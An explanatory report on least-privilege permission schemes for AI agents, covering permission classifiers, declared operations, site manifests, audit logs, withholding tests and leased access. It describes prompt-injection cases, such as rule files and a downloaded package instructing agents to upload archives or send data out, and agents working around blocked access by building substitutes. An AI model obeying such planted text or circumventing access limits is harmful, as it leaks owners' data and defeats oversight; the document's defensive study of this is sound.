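Before running the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real use: fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and precision, the share of granted permissions that are needed, had to average at least 0.90 across the permission types. No setting met both. Lowering the confidence the classifier needed to grant a permission mostly replaced missing permissions with unneeded ones. Moving RoBERTa-large from its strictest setting to its loosest cut the share of tasks lacking a needed permission from 27% to 16%, but raised the average risk score of the unneeded permissions from 0.42 to 0.97.

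The unneeded grants were easier to reduce than the omissions. Three permissions accounted for 58% of them at the recommended setting, and Noyan blames much of this on coarse permissions, such as one that covers reading any company database. The omissions were spread almost evenly over 12 permissions, so no single rule would remove most of them.

In the study, the full system removed 84.4% of the exposure that an agent with all 15 permissions would have, compared with 27.9% for limits based on department alone. This measure also counts the removal of permissions the task needed, so a gate that granted nothing would score 100%. The risk scores are a better guide to what remained. All 15 permissions together score 31, while those the classifier granted at its recommended setting scored an average of 4.89 per task. Of that, 0.53, or about 11%, was unneeded, which is a good result for predictions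 made from a description alone. However, the tasks came from one invented policy document, and real requests may be harder to classify.

Excess permissions can even cause an agent to lose permissions it needs. Noyan tested rules that break up dangerous pairs, for example by removing web requests from an agent that can also read the company database. When agents bypassed the classifier and held everything their department allowed, these rules blocked 57 legitimate tasks. Only one of those tasks needed both permissions in the pair. The other 56 were blocked because the agent also held a permission the task didn't need, and the rule removed the one it did need.

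### Declaring a calculation

A permission to transfer money doesn't specify the amount or the recipient. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose a system called PAuth that authorises the particular operation the user's request implies. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account:

1. The user reviews the task and submits it, and each bank's server receives it.
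2. Chase's server uses a language model to work out which call to expect, namely a payment to Citi of the Citi balance divided by four.
3. Citi's server returns the balance in a signed record that the agent can't alter.
4. Chase's server compares the agent's request with the expected call. If the balance is $400, it accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. It asks the user about a payment of $101 or one to anybody else.

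The declaration is exact even though nobody knows the amount when the user submits the task. A plan can therefore depend on what the agent learns without needing a broad permission, as long as the request specifies how to use the new information.

In tests on banking, travel, shopping and two kinds of office work, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks, 44 of which needed at least three calls, and blocked all 634 calls that the researchers had altered. With only 100 tasks, the true rate of wrongly questioned tasks could still be about 3%. The benchmark is also called AuthBench but is unrelated to the one for file policies.

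The results depend on the demanding assumptions that the request is unambiguous, the user reviews it carefully, and every server can interpret it correctly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that dividing a task into authorised operations can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, which the agent could reduce by restating the task for the user to confirm. This is a fair defence of their criticism of OAuth, since a permission to transfer money is too broad however clear the request is. But an agent that has to declare its access for an ambiguous request can't set the ambiguity aside. Many requests also contain no formula to check. For example, "Fix the failing build" doesn't specify which files will have to change.

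MiniScope, another system for tool-calling agents, uses the permissions that providers already offer. According to Yan, it reconstructs providers' permission hierarchies from their OAuth configurations. Using existing permissions should make MiniScope easier to adopt than PAuth, but the scopes remain coarse, and it doesn't solve the problem of tasks for which Xu found no single smallest grant.

### Limits set by the user

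Users can state what an agent must never do without them, instead of predicting what a task needs. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task, one group first set such rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions through prompts. They let 148 unrequested actions through, 133 by approving a prompt and 15 under an "allow" rule. They blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who had to approve every action. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

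It isn't clear why people approved more unrequested actions after writing rules, because the two arrangements differed in several ways. Their preference for "ask" is easier to understand. Three of the four categories were too broad for a firm rule, because they included both actions that were part of the task and actions that weren't. "Never delete" would have blocked a deletion the task required, and "always allow" would have let the other deletions through.

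Users also make mistakes when they decide which data to share for a specific request. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues used valid responses from 203 people, who considered requests such as booking a flight and decided which of their data an imaginary assistant could share. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task didn't require.

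| Behaviour | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Never shared unnecessary data | 3.0% |
| Never withheld necessary data | 8.9% |
| Made the appropriate choice for at least 90% of the data | 18.7% |

Participants shared too much considerably more often than too little. When they mistook unnecessary data for necessary data, they shared it about 78% of the time. Even when they recognised it was unnecessary, they refused to share it in only 62.5% of cases. They probably withheld some necessary data deliberately. They withheld their social security number in 46.3% of the cases where a task needed it, and may have preferred to abandon the task. Counting this as an error assumes that users should always want the task to succeed.

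Wu, Yang and colleagues then built a model that predicts users' decisions with 85.1% accuracy, which could reduce the number of prompts. But the study shows that these decisions often differ from what a task needs, so even a model that predicted them perfectly would reproduce users' excessive sharing.

### Limits published by a website

Permission manifests can also come from the owner of the resource. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a file called `agent-permissions.json`, which a website publishes to tell agents how they may interact with its pages. It follows the example of `robots.txt`, the file that tells search engines which pages they may visit. A travel site might include this rule:

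```json
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#confirm-booking",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
}
```

The rule lets an agent press the booking button only after a person has confirmed. Other rules can limit how often an agent acts. The software that controls the agent's browser can check these rules before each click. The file may also contain guidelines in ordinary language that the agent's model has to interpret, such as a ban on unsolicited messages. An attacker could plant instructions in those guidelines, so Marro and colleagues advise treating them as untrusted text.

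A site's manifest lists what the site allows agents to do, which may be more than a particular task needs. If the site allows agents to search, post and book, an agent that only has to check a fare should still declare only the search. The manifest is useful as an upper limit, because a plan can be checked against it before the agent starts. That check may be incomplete, since individual pages can override the manifest and an agent may not find their rules until it opens them.

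The proposal leaves enforcement to others, so a dishonest agent can ignore the file. Marro and colleagues built a software library for agents and a tool that generates manifests, but didn't run an experiment. It remains unknown whether sites would write accurate rules and agents would follow them.

### When the request leaves something out

All these methods work better when the user has said what the agent should act on. Researchers tested what happens when the user hasn't by giving Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode 69 families of infrastructure tasks in 2,208 wordings. Within each family, the environment and the safe action stayed the same, and the instructions varied only in how clearly they expressed the intention, identified the target and indicated how much a mistake could affect.

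The agents mostly guessed. Depending on the combination of agent and model, 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, for example by acting on the wrong target or doing more than the task required. Unclear targets made the results much worse, and the agents were barely less willing to act when there were signs that a mistake could do wide damage. Many of the instructions were deliberately vague, so these rates don't describe everyday use.

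If a request doesn't identify the target, even a better model or classifier would have to guess or ask, just as the agent does. A declaration could still help the user catch a wrong guess before the agent changes anything, for example if it names the live database when the user meant the test one. A declaration that lists only "write to databases" wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### How far the comparison with apps holds

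When testing reveals that an app lacks a permission, one correction serves every user. A plan for a new task has no earlier run to learn from. The experiments support this concern. In AuthBench, models often omitted needed permissions from policies they wrote without running the task, and even the best of the three classifiers did so for 11% of tasks. If each task independently had that chance of an omission, the probability that ten tasks in a row would all have complete declarations is

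$$(1-0.11)^{10} \approx 0.31$$

None of these experiments compared a first declaration with a tested and corrected one, so they don't show how many omissions a trial run would catch. The contrast is also weaker for repeated work, because a company could test the declaration for a weekly report and reuse it. The agent might still choose different tools the following week.

An omitted permission can also be harder to recognise in an agent's work. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes a test in which the operating system restricted coding agents' network access, file access and privileges without notifying them. Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by up to 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by up to 167.3%. Failed runs tended to continue until they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. The restrictions were general security settings, so the test can't show how often declarations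 omit a needed permission. But it suggests that a missing permission may lead an agent to a wrong answer, whereas in an app it would show up as a broken feature.

The second suggested difference is that an agent's needs change as it learns. Parkinson and colleagues argue that useful agents need authority that can change, and Wu, Yang and colleagues argue that permissions granted at installation suit agents poorly because their behaviour takes shape while they run. These arguments are plausible, but some changes are predictable enough to declare in advance. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. At first it needs only the first file, a test and the command to run it. Its declaration lists the second file as available on demand, so the agent can get access when it reaches that step and then loses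 it afterwards. The same rule doesn't let it open an unrelated file of notes.

PAuth does something similar for values the agent doesn't know yet. In both cases, someone knew in advance what kind of change to expect. Neither system can declare a need that nobody foresaw, such as access to a third file that turns out to contain the real fault. None of these studies measures how often such needs arise, so the evidence that models omit needed permissions is much stronger than the evidence that agents' needs are too unpredictable to declare.

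## How can a plan's declared permissions be reconciled with observed use?

When an agent does the same kind of work repeatedly, its owner can correct the declared permissions as evidence accumulates. The owner can also log refused attempts, withhold a permission to see whether the work still succeeds, or grant it for a few minutes at a time. Outside investigators of phone apps and extensions mostly lacked these options.

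### From declaration to decision

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Before the agent reads any outside text, software records each permission that the plan requests and the part of the task that needs it.
2. Software outside the model checks every call against this record and refuses any call that the record doesn't cover.
3. The same software logs every call, including the ones it refuses.
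4. After a batch of runs, the owner compares the log with the declaration.
5. The owner keeps, removes, adds or shortens each permission, and the next run starts from the revised declaration.

For the second step, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends checking each access at the point of use instead of trusting a broad credential issued at the start. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* points out that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it becomes. This protection fails if the agent has another way to reach the resource. Parkinson and colleagues warn that tool servers may hold their own credentials, which would not appear in a record of the agent's permissions.

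*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and examines five commercial agents. It found that the commercial agents tended to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission prompts. If a model judges each call, it may allow a call in one run and refuse it in the next, which makes the runs hard to compare.

Logging at the enforcement point captures blocked actions as well as completed ones. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a signed, timestamped record of the action, the policy decision and the outcome. Microsoft advises customers to log the agent's identity, its role and scope, the resource, the action, the user it acts for, and an identifier that links the call to its effects in other systems. A simplified entry might look like this:

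```json
{
  "run": 17,
  "agent": "build-repair",
  "on_behalf_of": "dana",
  "operation": "read",
  "resource": "shared-library/src",
  "declared": false,
  "decision": "refused",
  "time": "2026-09-14T10:42:07Z"
}
```

The entry also needs any details that determine the action's effect. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a draft internet standard called AIMS requires logs to include the requested action but doesn't require arguments such as the recipient. In a log that met only this minimum, an e-mail to a customer would look the same as an e-mail to a thief. The paper also recommends testing a log's completeness against a record that the agent doesn't write. For a coding agent, this could be the code host's history of changes.

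A call can do more than its name suggests. For example, a command that runs tests may also alter files. Tu and Tu therefore audit each action twice, once before it runs and once from its observed effects.

### Four outcomes

Let D be the declared permissions, N the needed permissions, and A the permissions the agent tries to use. Suppose the owner grants everything in D and the software refuses everything else.

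| Outcome | Set | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Declared and used | D ∩ A | The task needs it, or the agent uses it out of habit |
| Declared but unused | D \ A | The task never needs it, or needs it only rarely |
| Undeclared but attempted | A \ D | The declaration left something out, the agent took a wrong turn, or planted text misled it |
| Used but unnecessary | (D ∩ A) \ N | A narrower way of doing the task exists |

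The log can't show whether a use was necessary. To find out, the owner has to withhold the permission and see whether the task still succeeds.

An omission may also not show up in the log. If the agent can see its declaration, it may never attempt a call that the software would refuse, and use a worse solution instead. The missing permission is then in N but not in D or A. The owner has to look for such cases among the failed runs.

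### Thirty repairs of a build

In an invented example, a company uses an agent to repair failed builds of one software project. The agent starts with seven declared permissions, and the company reviews the log after 30 runs, each on a different failure.

| Permission | Declared | Runs in which the agent tried to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the project's code | Yes | 30 |
| Run the tests | Yes | 30 |
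| Write to a separate repair branch | Yes | 28 |
| Download packages from a public registry | Yes | 12 |
| Read the issue tracker | Yes | 30 |
| Change the build settings | Yes | 0 |
| Publish a release | Yes | 0 |
| Read a shared library's code | No | 5, all refused |
| Send data to an unfamiliar address | No | 1, refused |

The agent needs to read the code, run the tests and write its repairs somewhere. It needs the package registry less often, so the company could grant that access only when a repair requires it.

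The refused attempts call for opposite decisions. In all five runs that involved the shared library, a change in the library had broken the build, so the company should let the agent read the library. The attempt to send data followed an instruction hidden in a downloaded package. The company should keep refusing that permission and investigate the package. If the company automatically declared every permission the agent tried to use, an attacker could add permissions by planting instructions.

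The company should also count runs instead of attempts. In the coding-agent tests reported in *Permission Denied*, runs that hit the network restrictions averaged 10.5 network refusals each, because agents kept trying. A single run with many retries could therefore make a permission look more important than it is.

The log records no changes to build settings and no published releases in 30 runs. Repairing a build never requires publishing a release, so the company can remove the release permission based on the task description alone. But a faulty setting can break a build, and the repair may require changing it. Before deciding whether to remove the build settings permission, the company needs to know how much it can infer from 30 runs without use.

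### What no use in 30 runs shows

Suppose each run has the same chance p of needing a permission, independently of the others. The chance that n runs pass without any use is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving for p gives

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs without use | Exact 95% bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
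| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

After 30 runs without using the permission, the agent might still need to change the build settings in up to about one repair in ten. At that rate, it would have a 95% chance of needing the permission at least once in the next 30 runs. The company would need 59 runs without use to bring this upper bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

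Medical researchers use the same calculation when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and advises reviewers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked. For an agent's owner, the equivalent question is whether the log would have recorded any use of the permission. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that also works for other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the company would replace 0.05 with 0.01, and 30 runs without the permission being used would give a bound of about 14%.

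The assumption of independence matters more than the choice of confidence level. If the 30 runs had been five attempts at each of six failures, n would be 6 and the bound would be 39% for a permission whose use depends entirely on the failure. Rerunning one failure many times can show how the agent's choices vary, but not which permissions next month's failures will require. The runs can also miss a permission that only a seasonal task needs, as a cloud provider's 90-day window can.

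### Withholding a permission on purpose

The agent read the issue tracker in every run, so more runs won't show whether it needs that access. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a direct test. The tool, also called Aletheia, examines the rule files that tell coding agents about a project's conventions. An attacker can add instructions to these files, such as one to upload an archive before starting work.

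Aletheia works as follows:

1. A language model translates the rule file into a list of permissions, each with an operation and a resource.
2. The agent does a task in a sandbox that grants the whole list, along with the baseline access that the task itself requires.
3. Aletheia restores the project to its original state, withholds one permission and runs the same task again. It repeats this for each permission on the list.
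4. Functional tests, written independently of the rule file, check the result of every run.

If C is the full set of permissions, C⁻ᵖ the set without permission p, and 𝒜 the operations that a set allows, then p counts as unnecessary for this task when

$$\text{Pass}(C)\;\land\;\text{Pass}(C^{-p})\;\land\;\mathcal{A}(C^{-p})\subsetneq\mathcal{A}(C)$$

The last condition guards against removals that change nothing. If the agent may read a whole folder, withholding permission to read one file in it has no effect, so a successful run would not show whether the agent needs that file.

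In the researchers' main example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function, and the rule file tells it to upload an archive first. The upload requires permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to an outside server. Aletheia needs four runs, one with all three permissions and one without each. The agent still sees the instruction to upload, so the test changes only what it can do. (The SkillScope tool from Wu and colleagues removes the action itself.)

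Shi and colleagues tested Aletheia on 314 rule files that contained attacks and 85 that didn't. It flagged all 314 attacks and wrongly flagged three harmless files (3.5%). With only three errors, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. Checking a harmless file took an average of 44 seconds and cost $0.22. The perfect detection rate is weak evidence because every test used the same simple task, renaming a function, for which almost any extra access is unnecessary. A rule about publishing releases might be legitimate in general and still fail the test.

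Aletheia's most important weakness is that it tests permissions one at a time. Suppose an agent has two editing tools and either can make the change. The task still succeeds if either tool is removed, so both look unnecessary, but it fails if both are removed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that each permission is individually unnecessary.

An owner could avoid the problem by making removals cumulative. If a run succeeds without a permission, that permission stays out while the owner tests the next one. For the seven permissions in the build example, this takes eight runs if every run gives a reliable answer, while testing every combination would take 128. The result depends on the order, because the owner will remove whichever editing tool is tested first, so it makes sense to start with the most dangerous permission.

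Agents also vary from run to run. If an agent completes a task 80% of the time with or without a permission, one pair of runs, with and without it, has only a 64% chance of showing that the permission is unnecessary. A single pair can also make a useful permission look unnecessary. If a permission raises the success rate from 50% to 90%, both runs will still succeed 45% of the time. The permission is strictly unnecessary, since the task can succeed without it, but an owner who removed it would lose many successful runs. Shi and colleagues also point out that a failed run without the permission doesn't prove the permission necessary, because the agent might have failed anyway.

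The company in the build example could therefore rerun 20 old failures with the issue tracker and 20 without. If the agent repaired 18 in each set, the tracker would look unnecessary, but with so few runs, removing it could still plausibly lower the true success rate by nearly 20 percentage points. The company might remove the access anyway if strangers can post in the tracker, because they could plant instructions for the agent there.

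The functional tests can also be wrong. In one task in *Permission Denied*, agents under tight restrictions built the required program in a folder where they were allowed to write, but the benchmark checked a different location and failed every run. With a corrected check, 80.6% of the runs passed. A removal test using the original check would have missed all these successes.

### Access that ends with the step

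The build agent needs the package registry in some runs, and even then only for part of the run. *Lingering Authority* tests a system called PORTICO that grants such access for one step and then withdraws it:

1. The agent requests access to a resource that its declaration lists as available on demand.
2. PORTICO checks the request against the declaration and the current phase of the task, then issues a temporary handle, a reference that works only for that resource and operation.
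3. The agent uses the handle to read or change the resource.
4. When a trusted event shows that the step is over, PORTICO removes the handle and rejects any later attempt to use it.

A trusted event might be a successful test that PORTICO itself started. The agent can't extend a grant by writing that it needs more time, or end one by announcing that it has finished.

The study isolated the effect of withdrawal by comparing PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs of one test. When the agent tried to reuse its access afterwards, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. This confirms that withdrawal works, but the researchers set up the late attempts, so the result doesn't show how often agents would make them in ordinary use.

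The study gives a better idea of how useful flexibility is. It ran 37 coding tasks five times each, and many of the tasks needed access beyond the initial list.

| Arrangement | Completed runs | Runs that stayed within the task's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Initial list only | 21% | 100% |
| Initial list plus temporary grants | 87% (161 of 185) | 100% |
| Broader fixed list | 97% (180 of 185) | 92% |

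Most of the loss from a tight list therefore disappeared when agents could ask for more. Some of the remaining failures came from grants that were too narrow and from resources the declaration hadn't made available on request. Withdrawing access can also cause failures. In a supplementary test on real code repositories, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 runs, while the version that never withdrew access completed all 42. Some declarations had closed a grant too early or provided no way to reopen it, and some agents didn't ask for a new one.

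### A baseline that the owner can change

Elastic least privilege, the proposal by Parkinson and colleagues, adds time limits, prices and a way to revise the declaration. It sets three levels of access:

- The baseline is the small set of permissions that the agent always holds.
- The envelope is everything the agent may request without a change of policy.
- The ceiling rules out some operations and combinations altogether. For example, an agent that has read untrusted text and private data may not also write to a public place.

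The system grants any permission above the baseline as a lease. In the proposal's example settings, permission to read lasts at most 60 minutes and permission to write at most 20. The agent can return a permission early, and the system takes it back when the lease expires or the agent's budget runs out.

The agent pays for leased access by the minute, at the rate

$$\rho = s\sum_g h_g w_g$$

Here w is a permission's weight (1 for reading, 3 for writing), h is a surcharge for repeated requests, and s is a multiplier that rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. The agent sees the charge for each possible action and the current charge for its idle permissions. These charges are meant to steer its choices, while the ceiling and the budget limit it even if it ignores the charges.

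Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with an agent repairing a build in a public repository. It has already read untrusted text, so s is 1.5. Reading the code costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to a public place brings the agent closer to the forbidden combination, which raises s to 3, so reading and writing together cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. A surcharge for the second request raises this to 14.

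| Plan | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read for 6 minutes, then read and write for 6, then return both permissions | 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 | 93 units |
| Request both permissions at the start and keep them for 20 minutes | 20 × 12 | 240 units |

These figures come from a short simulation with settings chosen for illustration, which Parkinson and colleagues say isn't an empirical result. In the same simulation, an agent that requested both permissions at the start but returned them after 12 minutes would accumulate 144 units. About two-thirds of the saving therefore comes from returning the permissions promptly, and one-third from waiting to request write access.

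It is unclear whether agents would respond to the prices. Parkinson and colleagues note that agents might ignore the costs, or keep them down at the expense of finishing the task. The budget limits an agent whether or not it cooperates, but that limit can be loose. With the example's full budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute, the guaranteed limit over an hour is 900 units, enough to hold five write permissions the whole time. The multiplier would reduce this in practice.

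Under the proposal, the system also suggests adding a permission to the baseline if the agent has leased it in a large enough share of recent tasks, and removing one that has gone unused for long enough. The owner makes both decisions, because frequent use shows that the work needs a permission but not that the agent can safely hold it all the time.

The company with the build-repair agent might revise its declaration like this:

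| Permission | New status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the project's code, run the tests | Baseline | Used in every run |
| Write to a repair branch | 20-minute lease | Used in 28 runs, but only at the end of each |
| Download packages | Lease | Used in 12 runs |
| Read the shared library | Lease | Five repairs needed it |
| Change the build settings | Lease, with the owner's approval | Unused, but up to about 10% of repairs might need it |
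| Read the issue tracker | Removed | Repairs succeeded about as often without it |
| Publish a release | Removed | No repair requires it |

If the company had set the threshold for suggestions at 80% of runs, the system would propose adding write access to the baseline. The company could reasonably decline, since a lease is a small burden on the agent and keeps it from changing code while it is still reading untrusted text. Microsoft similarly recommends a minimal baseline role with temporary increases, regular removal of stale permissions, and fresh approval whenever the work changes materially. It doesn't report results from following this advice.

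### What tight limits cost

*Permission Denied* measures how much worse coding agents perform under restrictions. The researchers tested 12 combinations of a model and its surrounding software on 89 tasks, with three runs per task at each level of restriction. At the loosest level, the agent had full administrator rights, an open network connection and a writable file system. At the strictest, it ran as an ordinary user, could write to only a few folders and could reach only a fixed list of internet domains.

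Under the strictest policy, all 12 agents cost more and their success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, and its costs rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its costs rose by 167.3%. An owner who looked only at success rates would therefore miss much of the restrictions' effect.

Part of the loss was unavoidable because seven tasks required something the policy prohibited, so no agent could complete them. On the other 82 tasks, scores fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points. The researchers then divided those 82 tasks by whether the benchmark's own solution still worked under the policy.

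| Benchmark's own solution | Tasks | Success without restrictions | Success under the strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still worked | 50 | 73.8% | 71.8% |
| No longer worked, but another solution did | 32 | 70.3% | 54.5% |

The two-point fall in the first row could be due to chance. Restrictions that left the usual solution intact therefore did little harm, and most of the damage came from blocking something the usual solution needed. A complete declaration might also do little harm, although a minimal one would be stricter than this policy, which let agents read files everywhere and reach 205 domains. An agent that can see its declaration, unlike the agents in these tests, might also waste less effort.

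An owner can use the same check before revising a declaration by replaying past successful runs under the proposed limits. In the build example, the company could replay its successful repairs without the issue tracker or the release permission. If a repair failed, that would suggest the proposed declaration omitted a permission the agent needs, and the company could find this out before the agent did. The replay wouldn't show which permissions the agent would need to repair a new kind of build failure.

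Undetected omissions lead to more failed and costlier runs because agents rarely stop when they lack access. On the 82 solvable tasks, the strictest policy raised the share of runs that timed out from 12.0% to 16.4% and the share with a wrong solution from 12.8% to 15.5%, but early stops rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. In a closer study of two tasks, the agent usually abandoned the blocked route and built a substitute, for example by compiling its own tools from source, and the median cost of a run roughly tripled. The enforcement software could pause a run after several refusals of the same permission and ask the owner about it. Parkinson and colleagues propose combining such requests, which would reduce 22 questions to one in their simulated attack. They would also write the explanation from the system's own records, because planted text may control the agent's account of why it needs access.
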